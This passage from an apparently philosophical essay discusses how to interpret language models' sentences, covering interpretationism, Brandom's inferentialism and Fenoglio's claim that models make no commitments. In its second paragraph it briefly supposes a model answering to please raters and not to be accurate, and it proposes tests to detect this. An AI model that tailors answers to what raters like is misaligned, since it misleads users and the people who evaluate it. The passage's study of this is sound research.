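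A causal condition would favour the first interpreter, since people wrote the training texts in response to a city. But this adds a constraint beyond making the system's sentences true. According to the abstract, we must either find and justify such constraints or give up interpretationism.

Other interpretations are easier to tell apart. A system asked whether Lyon is north of Marseille might answer "yes" because it believes this and aims to be accurate, or because it believes raters like that answer and aims to please them. These interpretations predict different answers whenever raters are wrong, so researchers can test them with questions that people often get wrong.

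### Giving and asking for reasons

Inferentialists hold that a sentence's meaning comes from how people use it when they reason together. According to Robert Brandom, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to that claim and to what follows from it. If she asserts that Lyon is north of Marseille, she is also committed to Marseille being south of Lyon. If others challenge her, she may have to produce a map or take the claim back. They keep track of what she is committed to and what she is entitled to say.

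In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses this account to argue that only the human in a conversation with a language model follows these norms. A user can check the system's answer, rely on it or reject it, but the system doesn't commit itself to anything. Fenoglio therefore describes a hallucination as fluent text without entitlement, and denies that it is a failure of reasoning.

This description doesn't separate hallucinations from correct answers. If a system can never be entitled to a claim, it is no more entitled to say that Lyon is north of Marseille than to give a wrong date for someone's birthday. Fenoglio could reply that users supply the entitlement when they check an answer and accept it. But a user who checks these two answers will accept only the first, and we would still need to look at the system's training and mechanisms to explain why it got that one right and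 the other wrong.

Fenoglio holds that no behaviour could show that a system, however capable, had taken on a commitment. Research in which language models partly detect their own internal states doesn't show this either, since a system could report those states accurately without having to answer for the report. On his account, commitment depends on the system's position in a practice. Others must be able to challenge and sanction it, and it must bear the consequences of losing its entitlement. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that position.

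An inferentialist could use a weaker standard, asking only whether a system's sentences play the right role in inference. Yildirim and Paul mention theories of this kind, on which a word's meaning depends directly on its relations to other words and concepts. Behaviour would then count as evidence. Researchers could tell a system that the map it relied on had been printed upside down, and check whether it withdrew the conclusions that depended on the map and kept those that had other support.
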